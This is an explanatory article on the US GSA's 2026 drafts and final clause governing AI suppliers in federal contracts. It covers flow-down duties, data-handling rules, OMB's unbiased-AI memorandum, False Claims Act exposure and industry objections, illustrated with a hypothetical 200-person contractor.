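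GSA published one draft on 6 March and a very different one on 17 June. A third version took effect on 19 October. All three make the contractor (the company that signs with the government) answer for its AI suppliers, but they differ in which suppliers they cover and what the contractor must do about them.

The law firm Baker Botts illustrated the March draft with a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its model through a developer's API, on click-through terms it can't negotiate. By accepting the clause, it would certify that the developer complies with every provision.

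### How a flow-down clause works

The department has no contract with the developer. If the department wants the developer to delete the department's documents, it can require the company to put a flow-down clause about deletion in its contract with the developer. If the developer rents computers from a host, the developer may have to include the same clause in its contract with the host.

When something goes wrong, the claims follow the same contracts. If the host keeps the documents, for example, the department claims against the company, the company against the developer, and the developer against the host. If the company never got the developer to accept the term, the company can't pass the claim on and bears the loss.

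Flow-down clauses work well when the contractor is the bigger party. An aircraft manufacturer can tell a bolt supplier to accept the government's terms or lose the order. The 200-person company has no such power over a developer with thousands of customers.

### The two drafts compared

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had one category for suppliers. A "Service Provider" was any company outside the contract that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system". The contractor was responsible for the Service Provider's compliance with the whole clause, even if the Service Provider wasn't a subcontractor.

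The June draft instead had four roles, described in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An "LLM Developer" designs or trains the large language model (LLM) or makes it available. A "System Operator" hosts and runs it, a "System Integrator" configures it for a particular use, and a "Service Provider" delivers the finished product to government users. GSA wrote a separate flow-down clause for each role so a host would not have to accept a developer's duties. The developer in Baker Botts's example trains and runs the model, so the company would have had to pass two of the four clauses on to it.

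The table compares the March text with the accounts of the June draft in Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, and Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI system that the contractor supplies or uses for the contract | Language models that process government data |
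| Exemptions | None | Models embedded in common commercial products, or incidental to the purchase |
| Suppliers | One category | Four roles, each with its own flow-down clause |
| Government data | Use only for the contract; no training or improving models | The same, plus no selling it or passing it to unauthorised companies |
| Security incidents | Report within 72 hours, update daily, keep logs for 90 days | The same, plus 72 hours to report a supplier's known breach of the clause |
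| Change that makes a model less safe, more biased or less accurate | Notice within 7 days of identifying it | The same |
| Planned changes | 30 days' notice of a new supplier; "reasonable effort" to let the government try a new model for 15 or 30 days | 30 days' notice of a new supplier or model, plus a trial period |
| Conflicting terms | The clause overrides the contractor's and the supplier's terms | The clause overrides the contractor's terms and commercial agreements |
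| Breach | Suspension; after some terminations, the contractor pays the cost of removing the system | The same, but with a written warning, a chance to fix the problem and a cap on the cost |

The data rules in both drafts are stricter than the developers' standard promises not to train on customer data. Under the March draft, a supplier could keep the department's documents only to perform the contract, to support the product, or for another purpose that the contracting officer (the official in charge of the contract) had approved in writing. A developer that stores prompts for 30 days to check for misuse, as Anthropic does with its most capable models, would probably have needed that approval.

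The seven-day notice is of limited use because a contractor can't report a change it hasn't heard about. A contractor using Claude Sonnet 4 during the faults of August 2025 could have waited until 16 September to tell the department, because customers learned about the problem in that model around 9 September. That would have been 16 days after the worst hour and 12 days after Anthropic deployed its main fix.

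The March draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". In the same week, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to waive restrictions on military use of its models. Baker Botts thought GSA was turning the Pentagon's demand into a standard term for every AI vendor. The firm also pointed out that developers often train models to refuse questions they can't answer reliably, so a ban on refusals could conflict with the draft's requirement that answers be truthful.

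GSA dropped the broad licence in June and may also have dropped the ban on refusals. Pullin and colleagues report that it did drop the ban, but Letson and colleagues list the ban among the provisions that stayed.

### What the 200-person company could do

Suppose the department pays the company $600,000 a year, and the company pays the developer $40,000 for access to the model.

Under the March draft, the company would have struggled to comply. The clause was supposed to override the developer's terms, but a contract can't normally bind a company that hasn't signed it, so the click-through terms would still apply between the company and the developer. If a department employee asked for something that the developer's usage policy prohibits, the company would have to break one contract or the other. The company also couldn't switch off refusals that the developer had trained into the model,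 although the draft did not require anyone to retrain a model.

The March draft allowed the company and the department to revise the rules on data, privacy and model changes for a particular order, but not the paragraph that made the company responsible for its suppliers.

It could also have downloaded an American model and run it on its own machines. The developer would never receive the department's documents, so most of the data rules would be easy to meet. But the developer would still count as a Service Provider because it licensed the model. The company would also have to check the model for foreign components, which the March draft banned entirely. The company's other option was to give up the contract. Baker Botts expected companies that sell through GSA's main catalogue of contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, to have 60 days to accept the clause or leave.

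The June draft gave the company a more realistic option. The company could show that it had chosen and supervised its suppliers carefully by either passing on the flow-down clauses or obtaining an attestation, a statement from someone with authority at the developer that the developer had implemented the requirements. A large developer is unlikely to negotiate with a 200-person company, but it might write a single attestation for all its customers that sell to the government.

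Letson and colleagues warn that this route depends heavily on the attestation being accurate. Even a false attestation would leave the company better off than the click-through terms alone, because the company could base a claim on a specific written statement. However, the June draft did not excuse a company whose developer refused to sign anything. According to Pullin and colleagues, the draft also removed the right to revise terms order by order, so any change needed the contracting officer's written authorisation.

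### The memorandum on unbiased AI

Part of the clause carries out a White House policy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", which require truthful answers to factual questions and no favouring of an ideology. In December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04. An agency that buys a language model must obtain at least:

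- the usage policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer built and tested the model and what its limits are
- guidance for the people who will use it
- a way for those people to report answers that break the principles

Agencies can ask for more detail where they need it, such as how the developer tested for bias or how another company modified the model. They should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

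A reseller has to get the documents from the developer, but the memorandum gives it no right to them, because OMB can give orders to agencies but not to a private company's suppliers. This shouldn't matter much for the basic list, since the large developers publish their usage policies, model cards and user guides. The reseller can pass these on and set up its own address for complaints, though it also needs a contact at the developer who will act on the complaints. Unpublished bias tests are harder to get, and a reseller may have to sign a confidentiality agreement first. GSA's March draft eased this burden by asking contractors only for "existing commercial documentation".

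The 200-person company would have to write some of the documentation itself. A model card describes the model as the developer tested it. It doesn't cover the instructions the company wrote or the documents it connected, and either could bias the tool's answers.

The memorandum also increases the legal risk of a false certification. Baker Botts quotes a passage that makes compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". The firm reads this as preparation for claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. Courts can award three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false invoice. Anyone who knows about the falsehood can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. People filed 1,297 such cases in the 2025 fiscal year.

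If a court treated the department's whole $600,000 as a loss, the company would owe $1.8 million plus penalties. It could recover no more than $40,000 from a developer whose liability cap was 12 months' fees. But the court might find a much smaller loss, because the department did receive a working tool. The company also has two good defences. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government can't make a requirement material just by labelling it material. And a company that honestly relied on a developer's attestation didn't knowingly lie. But a company that certified compliance without checking anything might count as reckless, which is enough for liability under the Act.

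### Objections and the government's reply

In March, industry objected mainly to the draft's scope, the ban on foreign components, the unlimited licence and the way GSA was making the rule, according to Pullin and colleagues. GSA first allowed only 14 days for comments, but Baker Botts argued that a procurement policy with such wide effects requires 60. GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause at industry's request, as GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported.

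The June draft dealt with many of these complaints, so the comments in August focused more on suppliers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control". Most of them, it said, configure or use a model that someone else owns. They can't stop a developer's staff from reading conversations or guarantee that a model is neutral. They would also have to certify, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws, and developers don't usually give customers that information.

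The Coalition asked for a safe harbour, under which a contractor would not be liable if it failed to comply because a developer refused to cooperate. It also asked that contractors be required to make only commercially reasonable efforts to get information and commitments from developers.

Other commenters had narrower objections. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a trade association for contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which a contractor can download without the developer knowing. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Nvidia wanted duties to depend on who handles the government's data, regardless of who made the model.

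The government partly wants to get what it pays for. The law firm Jones Walker explained the ban on refusals in these terms, as an attempt to keep a vendor's commercial or political worries out of the government's work. GSA was also concerned about control, and when it asked for comments in June, it raised the possibility that someone could change a model and covertly affect the government's data or decisions while the contractor stayed the same. A contract that covered only the contractor's own conduct would not address that risk.

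The reply to the Coalition is that a buyer needs one company to hold responsible. The contractor chose the developer and profits from the tool, while the department has no contract with the developer. If the developer's refusal excused the contractor, the department would bear the loss, and contractors would have less reason to look for a developer willing to accept the terms.

This is a good argument against the safe harbour, but a 200-person company, like the small firm with its 200 shops, may be unable to pay for a developer's mistake or make the developer fix it. The Coalition's second request is more reasonable, at least for facts that only the developer knows. GSA could also help by negotiating a standard attestation with the few largest developers itself. It has bargaining power its contractors lack, and in 2025 it negotiated directly with OpenAI and Google over chat products for federal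 agencies.

### The clause in force since October

In late September, GSA issued the clause without waiting for a formal rule. It used a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations across many contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and could add it to existing contracts. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule. A formal rule will involve another round of comments. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November. If companies again have 60 days to accept, they must decide by early January 2027.

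The final clause drops the four roles. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the flow-down duties now apply to subcontractors that do certain AI work, and a subcontractor is any supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract. This is close to what Nvidia wanted. The clause still covers the developer in Baker Botts's example, which receives the department's documents through its API. If the company instead used a host that kept the documents from the developer, probably only the host would count as a subcontractor.

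The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, so it generally doesn't cover a contractor that uses a chatbot internally. But it explicitly covers document and productivity tools with AI features. In June, GSA listed a word processor with an embedded model as an example of an exempt product, so the clause may now cover some sellers that thought they were exempt.

The company must use "best efforts" when it vets its suppliers and report a material violation within 72 hours. It can use flow-down clauses, attestations and records of its checks to show compliance. The new wording sets a standard for choosing and overseeing suppliers, but the contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. A company that vetted its developer thoroughly could still be in breach if the developer trained on the department's documents, so the wording is not the safe harbour that the Coalition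 requested.

The clause expressly overrides click-through terms but, as in March, it can't change what the company has agreed with the developer. The government can suspend a model at any time. If it terminates an order for cause, the company's share of the cost of removing the system can't exceed 25% of that order's value, which is $150,000 for the $600,000 order. That cap does not limit damages under the False Claims Act.

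GSA also softened the rules on bias. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to configure a model to put accuracy and objectivity first, though the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, who welcomed the change, saying the earlier requirement was unworkable "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worried that officials could still reject a vendor by calling its model's answers ideological.

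Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the clause by requiring notice, early access to a replacement model and a chance to run their own tests, but warns that they won't have GSA's bargaining power. A shop could reasonably ask the small firm for two weeks to try its refund questions on a new model. The firm could agree only if the model's developer kept the old model running for that long.
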